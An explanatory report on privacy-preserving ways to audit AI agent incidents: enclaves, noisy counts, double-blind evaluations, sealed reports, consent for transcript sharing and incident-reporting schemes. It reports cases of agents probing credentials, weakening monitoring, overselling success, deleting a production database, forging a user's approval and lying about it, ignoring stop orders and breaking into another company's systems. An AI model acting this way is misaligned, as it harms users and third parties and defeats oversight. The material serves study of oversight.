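4. Reading. Inside the enclave, a small language model from Google's Gemma family reads the note and assigns it to a category, such as "reminder". The system resets the model before the next note, so nothing carries over.
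5. Adding up. Another program counts the notes in each category, limits how much any one upload can contribute, and adds noise.
6. Publication. The key service records that the system has used the note, and only then provides the key to the noisy totals. Google's analysts see those totals and nothing else.

A single batch can contain about 100,000 notes. The key service also prevents Google from processing the same notes repeatedly to average out the noise. It stores the record of past use together with the keys, so wiping one would destroy the other.

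Analysts can change the question they put to the model at any time. Lagzdin and Ramage (*Toward provably private insights into AI use*, 2025) explain that even a question designed to single out one person would be useless, because the analyst receives only a noisy count. They describe the protection as covering each user at ε = 1. However, Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload separately, so how well it protects a person's whole history depends on how often their phone uploads.

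Settings that the system calculates from the uploads need noise too. Suppose the software limits how many categories one upload may count towards, and sets that limit at the 83rd percentile of the batch. Alice's note belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. The exact 83rd percentile is then 1 if Alice's note is only "normal" and 2 if it is also "embarrassing". Cheu and colleagues therefore add noise to the percentile calculation.

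The phone's list fixes the programs and the noise, but not the instructions to the language model, because privacy doesn't depend on them. This is a weakness for an auditor, because an AI developer that processed its internal transcripts this way could show that nobody had read them and still ask the model a question too narrow to catch a stolen password. An auditor would want the list to fix the question too, and would need some evidence that the model answers it accurately.

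### What the hardware has to get right

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip provides the guarantee. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes, a procedure called *attestation*. Outsiders can build the same software from its published code and compare the hashes. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects it sees only scrambled data.

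Users therefore have to trust the manufacturer with the secrets and with the chip's lowest layer of software, which is not public. If the manufacturer helped the operator, or the secrets leaked, the operator could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and read everything sent to it. Cheu and colleagues assume that Google and its chip suppliers do not collude.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code is safe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws lessons from a system that Meta built to summarise encrypted messages without reading them. One is that developers should never trust data that the attestation does not cover. For example, if a program uses a settings file that the signed hashes do not cover, whoever controls the file can change what the program does without changing the signature.

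The hardware has also failed repeatedly. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues report that new vulnerabilities keep appearing, particularly in Intel's older SGX design, and that hardware is harder to repair than software. Many attacks use *side channels*, indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Google's system does not yet protect against these. Its operator could even estimate the length of a recording from the size of the encrypted upload.

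Google has responded by adding a second layer of protection. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding side channels, and describe a system that would keep individual data secret even if an enclave failed. Each phone encrypts its figures so that the server can add them while they are still encrypted. Small committees of phones then help decrypt the noisy total, which no committee member can decrypt alone. The server never decrypts an individual figure, inside the enclave or outside it.

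So far this extra protection works for sums but not for reading text, so the phone has to turn its data into numbers first. An AI developer could use it to pool counts of blocked connections with other companies. To search for attempts that nobody had counted, the developer would still have to decrypt transcripts inside an enclave, and one successful attack on the hardware could expose them all.

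### Sending the question to the records

The dental clinics from the earlier example want to know whether any agent tried to log in to their server, which doesn't require a pooled total. Instead of asking for the log, they could send the developer a short program that counts such attempts. The developer would check that the program returns only a number, run it and send back the result.

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft for this kind of exchange. Each organisation keeps its records on its own server and gives outsiders made-up records with the same structure. The outsiders use these to write a program, then submit it with rules for how it may use the real data and who receives the result. The program runs only if the organisation approves.

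When both sides have secrets, they need a neutral place to run the program. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) analyses this problem for tests of AI models. A developer wants to protect its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which are expensive to create and dangerous if they leak. An evaluator wants to hide the test questions, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

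*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used only public stand-ins. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's secret test. Anthropic and the institute approved the code, sent their files to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and shut the enclave down when the results were out. The data therefore left its holders, but only in encrypted form. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 71 seconds, and preparation and approval took the rest.

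In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a way to keep test questions hidden from a developer without revealing the model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test using its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

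Both sides also had code to protect. In the design by Trask and colleagues, a company may black out sensitive parts of its program, but those parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This lets the other side approve code it can't fully read.

The pilot did not quite achieve this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that rewriting all of Gemini's code to fit the approved list was too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system either. Google was also the cloud provider, and its own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI's questions were therefore safe only if Google ran its checks honestly and the chip makers did not help the company under test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, but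 Google published no safety score.

Both pilots tested models, not incident logs, and logs would raise problems that the pilots did not have to solve. AVERI could decrypt and grade the model's answers because a few answers reveal very little about the weights. But if a program searched Ines's transcripts and returned the passages it found, the auditor would receive the text that was meant to stay secret. The list of approved functions would not prevent this, since it stops code from leaking data while it runs but does not limit the final output. The developer would have to restrict that output to a number or a yes or no, and track how much a series of such answers revealed.

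The auditor, conversely, worries that the developer will load a log edited to hide problems. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern that a company could submit one version of a model for evaluation and sell another. The program could compute the Merkle root of the loaded log and compare it with a root published months earlier. This would expose changes made after that root was published, but not events the developer never recorded.

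Getting questions approved would probably be the biggest obstacle. The hardware slows calculations by less than 5%, but MINT Research reports that the main costs of the 2026 pilot were legal agreements and code review. A single approved question works for checking a claim like the one about the clinics' server. An open-ended investigation like that of Wijk and colleagues would need many questions, most of which nobody could write in advance.

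### Reports that stay sealed until something happens

Some records need to be read only if something goes wrong. A developer could encrypt its report of a near miss, deposit it with an outside body, and divide the key among several people so that none of them could open the report alone, an arrangement called a *threshold key*.

A straight line is enough to split a key so that any two of three keyholders can recover it. Suppose the key is 42. The developer picks a random slope, 17, and gives each keyholder one point on the line y = 42 + 17x. The regulator gets 59 (where x is 1), a staff representative gets 76 (where x is 2), and the developer's own safety team gets 93 (where x is 3). The regulator and the safety team can work out that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so its slope is 17 and it starts at 42 (where x is 0). The regulator alone can't find the key, because a line through one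 point can start at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, as in the example of the three companies, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three keyholders instead of two, the developer would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

Any two keyholders can open the report if the third loses a key or refuses to cooperate, which SCRAM would not allow because it requires unanimity. But two keyholders could also secretly open the report early, and the third might never find out. The choice of keyholders therefore matters more than the mathematics. If the developer appointed two of the three, the seal would not protect Ines from her employer.

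A system can also open a sealed record when a second report matches it, without requiring keyholders to decide. Callisto, an American non-profit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault, many of whom hesitate to be the first to name someone. A survivor enters details that identify the perpetrator, such as a phone number or a social media profile, and the entry stays sealed. If another survivor names the same person, the system alerts a counsellor, who contacts both survivors and explains their options.

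A design that Callisto published with academic cryptographers in 2018 uses the straight line again. The perpetrator's identifier determines a secret line, and each survivor's entry contains one point on it. A single entry can't be opened, but two entries from different people reveal the line and with it the key needed to open them. To turn an identifier into a line, the survivor's software needs help from a separate server, which does the calculation without learning the identifier. Someone who stole the entries therefore couldn't simply test a list of names against them, unless they also controlled that server.

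AI companies could file sealed reports under the name of a flawed program, a stolen password or a suspicious network address. OpenAI's responders found the Artifactory server compromised on 5 July. If they had filed a sealed report under its network name that day, and Hugging Face had later filed one under the same name, which appeared in its attack logs, the match might have brought the two companies together before 20 July. Neither would have revealed anything to the other until the reports matched.

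Such a system finds only exact matches, so two companies that described the same flaw in different words would never learn of each other's reports. A report would also stay sealed forever if nobody else noticed the event, as with the blocked login attempt by Ines's agent.

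## How would consent-based upload work, and who can consent?

Pooled counts and sealed reports keep transcripts private, but a researcher who wants to know why Ines's agent tried the clinics' password has to read the transcript, so someone must agree to share it. Start-ups that monitor other companies' agents already see cases like this, but few of their customers are likely to let them publish transcripts full of code and private data.

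### Four ways to collect real cases

One option is to work with people who have little to hide, such as open-source developers. *SWE-chat* does this, and by September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined, and of agents overselling their success in 1.8%.

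But people who volunteer their logs are not typical of users in general. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* filtered an earlier version of the collection down to 716 sessions and found that a random sample of 100 would include about 31 from the logging tool's own repository, so it capped each repository at four sessions. Open-source projects are also less likely to give an agent a customer's password or a patient's appointments.

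Researchers can collect far more data if they don't ask for consent. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public repositories, which was possible because GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents to anyone who can see the project. The dataset has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-chat has sessions. It also includes failures, which SWE-chat tends to miss because developers have to save a session's work before its log becomes public. The developers in AgentLogs had chosen to work in public, but nobody had asked them to take part in a study.

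Companies could instead share cases with a few trusted research centres, but it is unclear how many would agree. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own publications and two that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in February and March 2026. Two is few, given that these companies had already agreed to be assessed. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

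A third possibility is to ask the owner each time a monitor finds something. Most would probably refuse, but if even 1% agreed, researchers would have real examples to study. Some owners want the publicity. When an agent from Replit, a coding company, deleted a customer's production database, the story came out on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) says the attention forced Replit to update the agent. An owner who is happy to describe an incident may still not want to release the full transcript.

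Finally, the owner could share a redacted version, though this is much less useful unless researchers can still reproduce the behaviour from it. Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, a collection of 4,265 conversations from 43 developers that leaves out prompts, tool inputs and agent outputs. Researchers can use it to measure how much work an agent did, but not to tell whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. Replacing sensitive material often works better than deleting it. If Ines's company swapped the appointments for invented ones and the clinics' server for a dummy, researchers could rerun the session and see whether the agent tried the password again.

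### Asking about one incident

These options can be combined, and a request about a single incident is the most flexible way to do it. For Ines's session, it might go like this:

1. Detection. A monitor flags the blocked login. It has to read transcripts before anyone has agreed to share them, so where it runs matters. For a customer's sessions, it could run on the customer's own computer, where Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default.
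2. Notice. Ines receives a message explaining what the monitor found, who wants the transcript, what they would do with it and how long they would keep it. It says that she can refuse and that her manager will not see her answer.
3. Preview. Ines sees exactly what would leave, including files that the agent opened and she never did. She is unlikely to read through 62 tool calls, so the preview starts with the login attempt and the passages most likely to be sensitive.
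4. Redaction. Software replaces the password and the patients' details, and Ines removes her remarks about her manager. She then checks the preview again, because the software may have missed a secret or removed the evidence.
5. Choice of recipient. Ines can say yes to a named research centre and no to publication.
6. Upload. The system encrypts the approved version with a new random key, sends it to the chosen recipient and gives Ines a receipt.
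7. Withdrawal. Ines can use the receipt to change her mind. The system deletes its copy, destroys the key and tells the recipient to delete any copies too.

Detection is the hardest step to reconcile with consent, because a thorough search has to cover everyone's sessions. Anthropic searched for more cases like the four in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could not have made that claim if it had needed permission before reading each transcript. A company can make sharing optional and still search all its own sessions, but it should tell staff that it searches them.

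### What existing tools ask for

Some coding tools already let users send a session to the tool's developer, and one makes sessions public. The first two columns below follow Anthropic's *Data usage*, which sets out the terms for Claude Code. The third describes Entire, the logging tool behind SWE-chat.

| | Claude Code's request after a rating | Claude Code's /feedback command | Entire's public log |
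|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Anthropic asks the user | The user | A developer who turns on logging |
| What leaves | The conversation, the transcripts of any helper agents and the raw session log | The full conversation, including code | Prompts, replies and tool calls |
| Who receives it | Anthropic | Anthropic, and optionally the public through a GitHub report | Anyone |
| How long it stays | Up to six months | Five years | Until the developer removes it, and longer in other people's copies |

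The request after a rating comes closest to the seven steps. The tool uploads the transcript only if the user selects "Yes", the user can tell it never to ask again, and Anthropic may not train models on the transcript. But the request follows a question about how well the session is going, so it is not designed to find incidents. The terms mention no preview and offer no recipient except Anthropic. Before the upload, software removes text that matches known patterns of access keys, but source code and file contents are sent unchanged. In Ines's case, the upload would include the appointments and probably the password, since a password in a settings file need not match any known pattern.

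According to *Codex Telemetry*, a page of technical notes in a copy of the code for OpenAI's coding agent, the agent sends feedback only after the user confirms it, and attaches recent logs only if the user also agrees to that. Users can therefore report a problem without sharing logs of the session. In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI says that giving feedback shares the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.

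Terms also change. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company kept feedback transcripts for 30 days and promised not to train generative models on them. It now keeps transcripts sent through /feedback for five years and says it may use the feedback to improve its products. Someone who used /feedback under the old terms agreed to much less, so a record of consent should include the terms the person saw.

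Users have little chance to check afterwards what a company holds. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* says that no web page shows Claude Code users which of their transcripts Anthropic has, and that the same seems true of OpenAI's and Google's coding tools. A company may also find new uses for the data it holds. Commenting in Scientific American on software that detects users' frustration, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it. A list of users' sudden outbursts at an AI agent would interest employers as well as product teams.

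### Whose consent counts

Ines can't give away everything in her transcript, because most of it isn't hers:

| Part of the transcript | Who can agree to share it |
|---|---|
| Her messages, working hours and mistakes | Ines |
| The source code and the agent's reasoning | Her employer |
| The complaint, the password and the server's address | The clinics |
| The appointments | The patients, unless the law gives the clinics another ground for sharing them |

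Current tools differ in who can consent to an upload. An organisation that uses Claude Code can turn off both routes for sending transcripts. If it uses Anthropic's own service and leaves the settings unchanged, an employee can generally upload the company's code in a few keystrokes. For the data that companies produce when they test and customise OpenAI's models, sharing is off by default, and only the account owner can turn it on, for every project or for selected ones. That protects the company better, but the engineers whose work is in the data may have no say.

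An employer's permission to release its code is a commercial decision, but privacy law may govern Ines's consent to release information about herself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A clause in Ines's employment contract agreeing to all future uploads would fail to meet most of these requirements.

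It is harder to tell whether she can refuse. In their 2020 joint guidelines on consent, Europe's data-protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, so employers should not normally rely on their consent. The guidelines allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In their example, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees can validly consent to appearing in the background because those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming and are not penalised.

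A transcript request could come close to that standard if an outside body handled it, the employer saw only totals, and nobody received a bonus for agreeing. Ines would still have reason to worry because her team is small. Her manager could work out who had agreed if the transcript later appeared in a research paper, and might guess who had refused if it never did.

Her employer could rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in investigating safety incidents. It would then have to show that the upload was necessary and weigh its interest against hers, and she could object. In that case it should not also ask for her consent, because the authorities consider it unfair to tell people the decision is theirs when the company would go ahead on other grounds anyway. A company can still offer staff a veto, as long as it honours a refusal.

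Patients need the most protection and are the hardest to ask for consent. Their appointments count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and the developer normally holds them only to do a job for the clinics. Contacting every patient about one failed login would be slow and alarming. Researchers don't need to know which patient had which treatment, so replacing the appointments with invented ones solves most of the problem. The clinics should still have a say in whether the rest is uploaded, because the agent tried their password and they may not want outsiders to know that it was left in a settings file.

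If everyone has a veto, someone with a conflict of interest can use it to block an upload. Ines's employer, which built the model that misbehaved, could refuse almost any request on the ground that the transcript contains its code. If the employer could only insist on replacing the code, the rest of the transcript might still be shared.

### Withdrawing from a log that nobody can change

A right to withdraw requires deletion, which a tamper-evident log is supposed to make obvious. The system can support both by storing the transcript outside the log and putting only a commitment to it in the log. If a user withdraws, the system deletes the transcript, its decryption key and the random salt used in the commitment. The commitment stays in the log, so the Merkle tree's root doesn't change and every other entry can still be checked.

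European regulators have considered the same problem for blockchains. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the national authorities, compares what would remain on the chain in three designs:

| What the chain holds | What remains after deletion |
|---|---|
| Encrypted personal data | Text that nobody can read, until someone breaks the encryption or finds a leaked key |
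| A salted or keyed hash | A value that nobody should be able to link to the person, provided the hash function holds and the salt or key never leaked |
| A perfectly hiding commitment | A value from which nobody can recover or recognise the data |

In a perfectly hiding scheme, every possible record fits the commitment equally well with some random value, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal the original record. The salted hash described earlier is slightly weaker because its secrecy depends on the hash function. The board treats such a hash as personal data in its own right, so the GDPR still applies to it.

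Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, asked the board to confirm that destroying a key, or deleting the data kept off the chain, satisfies the right to erasure. The board adopted the final version of its guidance in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board accepts deleting the data kept off the chain if what is left is effectively anonymous, but advises against putting even encrypted or hashed personal data on a chain. It also says organisations should not rely on consent if their design offers no way to delete the personal data of the people in a transaction. Parts of the guidance don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself, although the board suggests the same precautions could be useful there.

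A developer could easily get the details wrong. Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key could recreate an entry's key after it was destroyed. The developer would also have to delete the encrypted content, including backups, or else give each shared transcript an independent random key. And if the log's plain-text fields included "engineer no. 418", Ines's number would stay in the log after she withdrew.

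Destroying a key also doesn't erase a copy that someone has already decrypted. A research centre could promise to delete its copy, or agree to read transcripts only on a machine that it can't copy from. Some uses can't be undone. Anthropic says that a chat a user deletes will not go into future training, but will stay in training runs already under way and in models already trained. A notice to Ines should state which uses she can still stop after a month, and that a court order to preserve records would override her request.

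Withdrawal also destroys evidence, because the clinics can't check what the entry said once the salt and transcript are gone. It would be safer to let Ines withdraw the copy she shared while the company keeps the firewall's brief record of the blocked login under its ordinary rules. A new log entry could also record that someone withdrew a transcript, and when, so an auditor would notice if withdrawals clustered around one bad week.

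### When people with incidents refuse

Even if every consent is valid, the transcripts that people share may give a false picture. Suppose that a company has a million transcripts and 100 of them contain an incident. People share 20% of the ordinary ones but only 2% of those with incidents, because an incident is embarrassing and may have legal consequences:

| | All transcripts | Shared transcripts |
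|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 199,980 |
| With an incident | 100 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 199,982 |
| Apparent rate of incidents | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The apparent rate is a tenth of the true one. When incidents are rare, a simple formula gives the distortion:

apparent rate ≈ true rate × (share of incident transcripts released ÷ share of ordinary transcripts released)

Here the fraction is 2 ÷ 20, and collecting more data doesn't change it. With ten million transcripts, an auditor would receive about two million containing 20 incidents, so the rate would still look like one in 100,000. With the original million, there is also a 13% chance that nobody with an incident would agree, leaving the auditor with nearly 200,000 transcripts and no incidents.

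Publishing the number of requests and refusals corrects much of this. If a monitor found all 100 incidents and the company asked about each one, it could report 100 requests, 2 agreements and 98 refusals. Outsiders would see that there might have been as many as 100 incidents, not just two, without reading the withheld transcripts. They could not be sure of the number, because some of the 98 might have been false alarms and the monitor might have missed other incidents.

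The range is much wider with a monitor that flags 1% of sessions, like Anthropic's, because nearly all of its 10,000 flags would be false alarms. At the same rates of agreement, people would share 1,980 of the false alarms and two of the incidents. They would refuse to share the other 8,018, and judging by the published figures, any of those could be an incident. A reviewer with permission to check a random sample of the refused cases inside the company could narrow this range without taking any text away.

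Asking people to share some randomly chosen ordinary sessions also helps. If the company reports that people agree to share 20% of those but only 2% of sessions with incidents, a reader can estimate the total in each group by dividing the number shared by the rate of agreement. Two shared incidents imply 100 in total (2 ÷ 0.02), and 199,980 shared ordinary sessions imply 999,900 (199,980 ÷ 0.2). This works only if the incidents that people share resemble the ones they withhold. People are probably least likely to share the worst incidents, so the correction may get the number of incidents right but understate their severity. A company could also keep its refusals low by not asking, so it should publish the number of flagged sessions that never led to a request.

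When nobody has counted the refusals, researchers can still show how much missing sessions could change a result. *SWE-chat* reports an average success score of 73.2 out of 100 for the sessions it captured. Suppose it missed some abandoned sessions that would each have scored zero. The average would fall to 65.9 if they made up 10% of all sessions and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. No one knows which figure is closest, but 73.2 may be too high.

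### Transcripts that people post themselves

Some users don't wait for a request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for posts about AI misbehaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for scheming and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They took only posts with an image or a link to a chat, since these were the most likely to include part of a transcript, and narrowed them down in stages:

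| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model thought might be relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for the strength of the evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging repeated reports | 698 |

In one incident, an agent wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then told the user that the user had written the message. In another, an agent kept deleting or archiving hundreds of emails after the user repeatedly told it to stop. In the most serious, which had a score of 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

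Claude Opus 4.6 did the final scoring. In a test on 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt, but 516 of the 698 incidents still scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Screenshots are easy to fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood. The study is good evidence that these behaviours happen outside laboratories, but weaker evidence of how many of the 698 incidents were deliberate.

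It can't show how common incidents are. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but the larger number counts posts that a model had already picked out as suspicious, and the abstract overstates by calling them all transcripts. Calculating the true rate would require the number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved, and most of those are never posted. Unlike in the earlier example, selection here inflates the apparent rate. If people posted one in 100 sessions with an incident and one in 100,000 ordinary ones, the million transcripts would produce about 11 posts, including one incident. The apparent rate would be 9%, when the true rate is 0.01%.

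The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming can't explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during those months, and people may have started using agents more or posting better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations from a growing tendency of models to misbehave using their data.

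The paper's approach to consent is reasonable but incomplete. The researchers used posts that people had shared publicly because they wanted to draw attention to a problem, and removed usernames before reviewing them. But the paper gives each example post's number and a link to it, which leads back to the account. The person who posted a screenshot may also have had no right to share what was in it.

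The sample leaves out most professional use because employees often can't publish their employer's transcripts. It is especially unlikely to include a developer's internal use. Ines could not post her session without exposing an unreleased model and a customer's password.

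## Do voluntary and confidential incident reports work?

Employees involved in an incident who can't publish the transcript may still be able to write a report that explains what went wrong and leaves out details such as source code or patients' appointments. People who propose such reports for AI usually point to aviation, where pilots and controllers have sent NASA confidential accounts of their own mistakes since the 1970s.

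### How pilots report to NASA

A 1974 airline crash revealed that different parts of American aviation had not been sharing safety information, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, recounts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more if the regulator never learned their names. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current rules for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which handles a report roughly like this:

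1. Filing. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else writes an account of a safety problem. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Screening. NASA looks for crimes and accidents. It passes crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.
3. Questions. If the account is unclear, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter.
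4. Receipt. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. The reporter now has proof of filing, and NASA no longer has the name.
5. Removing identities. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account. According to a presentation by NASA (2021), this includes the names of companies.
6. Use. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA once it has removed the identities, and publishes periodic findings for everyone.

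NASA staffs the system with retired controllers and mechanics and with active and retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, they cannot have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and says NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

Reporters keep the stamped strip because it can spare them a penalty. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. They must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and must prove that they filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. The FAA can still record that they broke a rule, and it can investigate anything it learns from another source, such as a radar record of a pilot straying into closed airspace.

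These protections do not cover accidents, which NASA tells people not to report to ASRS. Filing with ASRS also does not exempt anyone from reports that the law requires. ASRS was therefore never meant to replace investigations of serious events, and it mostly collects mistakes and near misses that those investigations would not cover.

### What the reports can measure

A single ASRS report can reveal a hazard. If a pilot reports nearly landing on a taxiway because its lights looked like those of a runway, the FAA can inspect the lights without knowing how many other pilots have made the same mistake. The pilot may also explain what they were thinking, which a radar record cannot show.

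The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events, because it depends on three things:

reports = events × share of events reported × reports per reported event

One incident can produce more than one report. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) explains that only the person named on the strip can receive immunity, so a captain can't file on behalf of a first officer. NASA also encourages everyone involved to file, since several accounts give a fuller picture. Suppose that one airport has 100 near misses in a year and people report 10% of them, once each. Another has 40, and people report half of them, an average of 1.5 times each. NASA would receive 10 reports about the first airport and 30 about the second. Judged by the number of reports, the second would look three times as dangerous, even though it had fewer than half as many near misses.

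The waiver also affects who files. AOPA says that pilots often report to qualify for it, so stricter enforcement could increase reports even if flying had become no more dangerous. A pilot who is confident that nobody noticed a mistake has less to gain from reporting it.

Removing identities makes individual accounts harder to check. Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it can't ask them further questions, and an outsider trying to compare the account with flight data might not have enough detail to identify the flight. Researchers can learn from ASRS what kinds of things go wrong and how, but they would need other records to find out how often, or whether a particular account is true.

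### A similar exchange for AI agents

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published draft rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the contributors included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into a few weeks earlier.

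Members would have to report an AI system that accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, or that breached confidential information. They would also have to report one that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it lacked permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft also covers "certain near misses", which might include the login that a firewall blocked during Ines's session. The draft makes events reportable whatever the intent behind them, so a company would still have to report an incident in which its agent mistook the target for part of a simulation.

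The draft sets out four steps:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls and traces of what the agent did, along with the identities, permissions and credentials involved. This is much stronger evidence than a written account, but also much more sensitive. A company would need to protect the preserved file and cancel any passwords it contains.

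SAFE would analyse incidents for recurring failures, then publish advice and, where appropriate, tests and detection rules that other companies could reuse. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

SAFE's backers present it as a counterpart to ASRS, and an Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder that experts could open after an accident. ASRS, however, relies on what people choose to write and sends accident reports elsewhere, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing accidents. SAFE would both collect candid reports of near misses and gather evidence about serious intrusions, combining two jobs that aviation keeps apart. A company's lawyers are likely to be much more cautious about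 reporting a serious intrusion than a pilot is about filling in a NASA form.

They would have good reason to, because SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Members would get no promise like the FAA's that a regulator won't use their reports against them, and a court might still want to see a confidential report. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, as many already share information about cyberattacks, and another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence of how members would behave after an embarrassing incident. The alliance published the August draft of SAFE as a request for comments, open to changes from anyone, so it didn't oblige any company to take part.

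### OpenAI's framework and its first six reports

OpenAI introduced its own system on 16 September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, even when it causes no security breach. Previously, OpenAI had tended to wait and publish several examples together, or add them to the documents that accompany a new model.

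Any employee may flag a case and ask for public disclosure. Safety and alignment staff then look into what happened, what remains uncertain and whether anyone outside the company needs a private warning. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
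| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further work | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, especially those involving third parties | None |

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that an employee whose request they reject can appeal to senior leaders. This is better than leaving the decision to the team whose model misbehaved, but nobody outside the company learns how many requests it rejected. OpenAI could publish that number without describing the cases.

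The third track has no deadline, which matters because it covers many of the cases that outsiders most need to hear about. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have belonged there. Waiting is sometimes sensible, for example when a model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software and an announcement would help attackers. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as it can, and to tell third parties in advance if a report would identify them. A deadline for privately telling the affected party would strengthen the framework without forcing OpenAI to reveal a flaw publicly.

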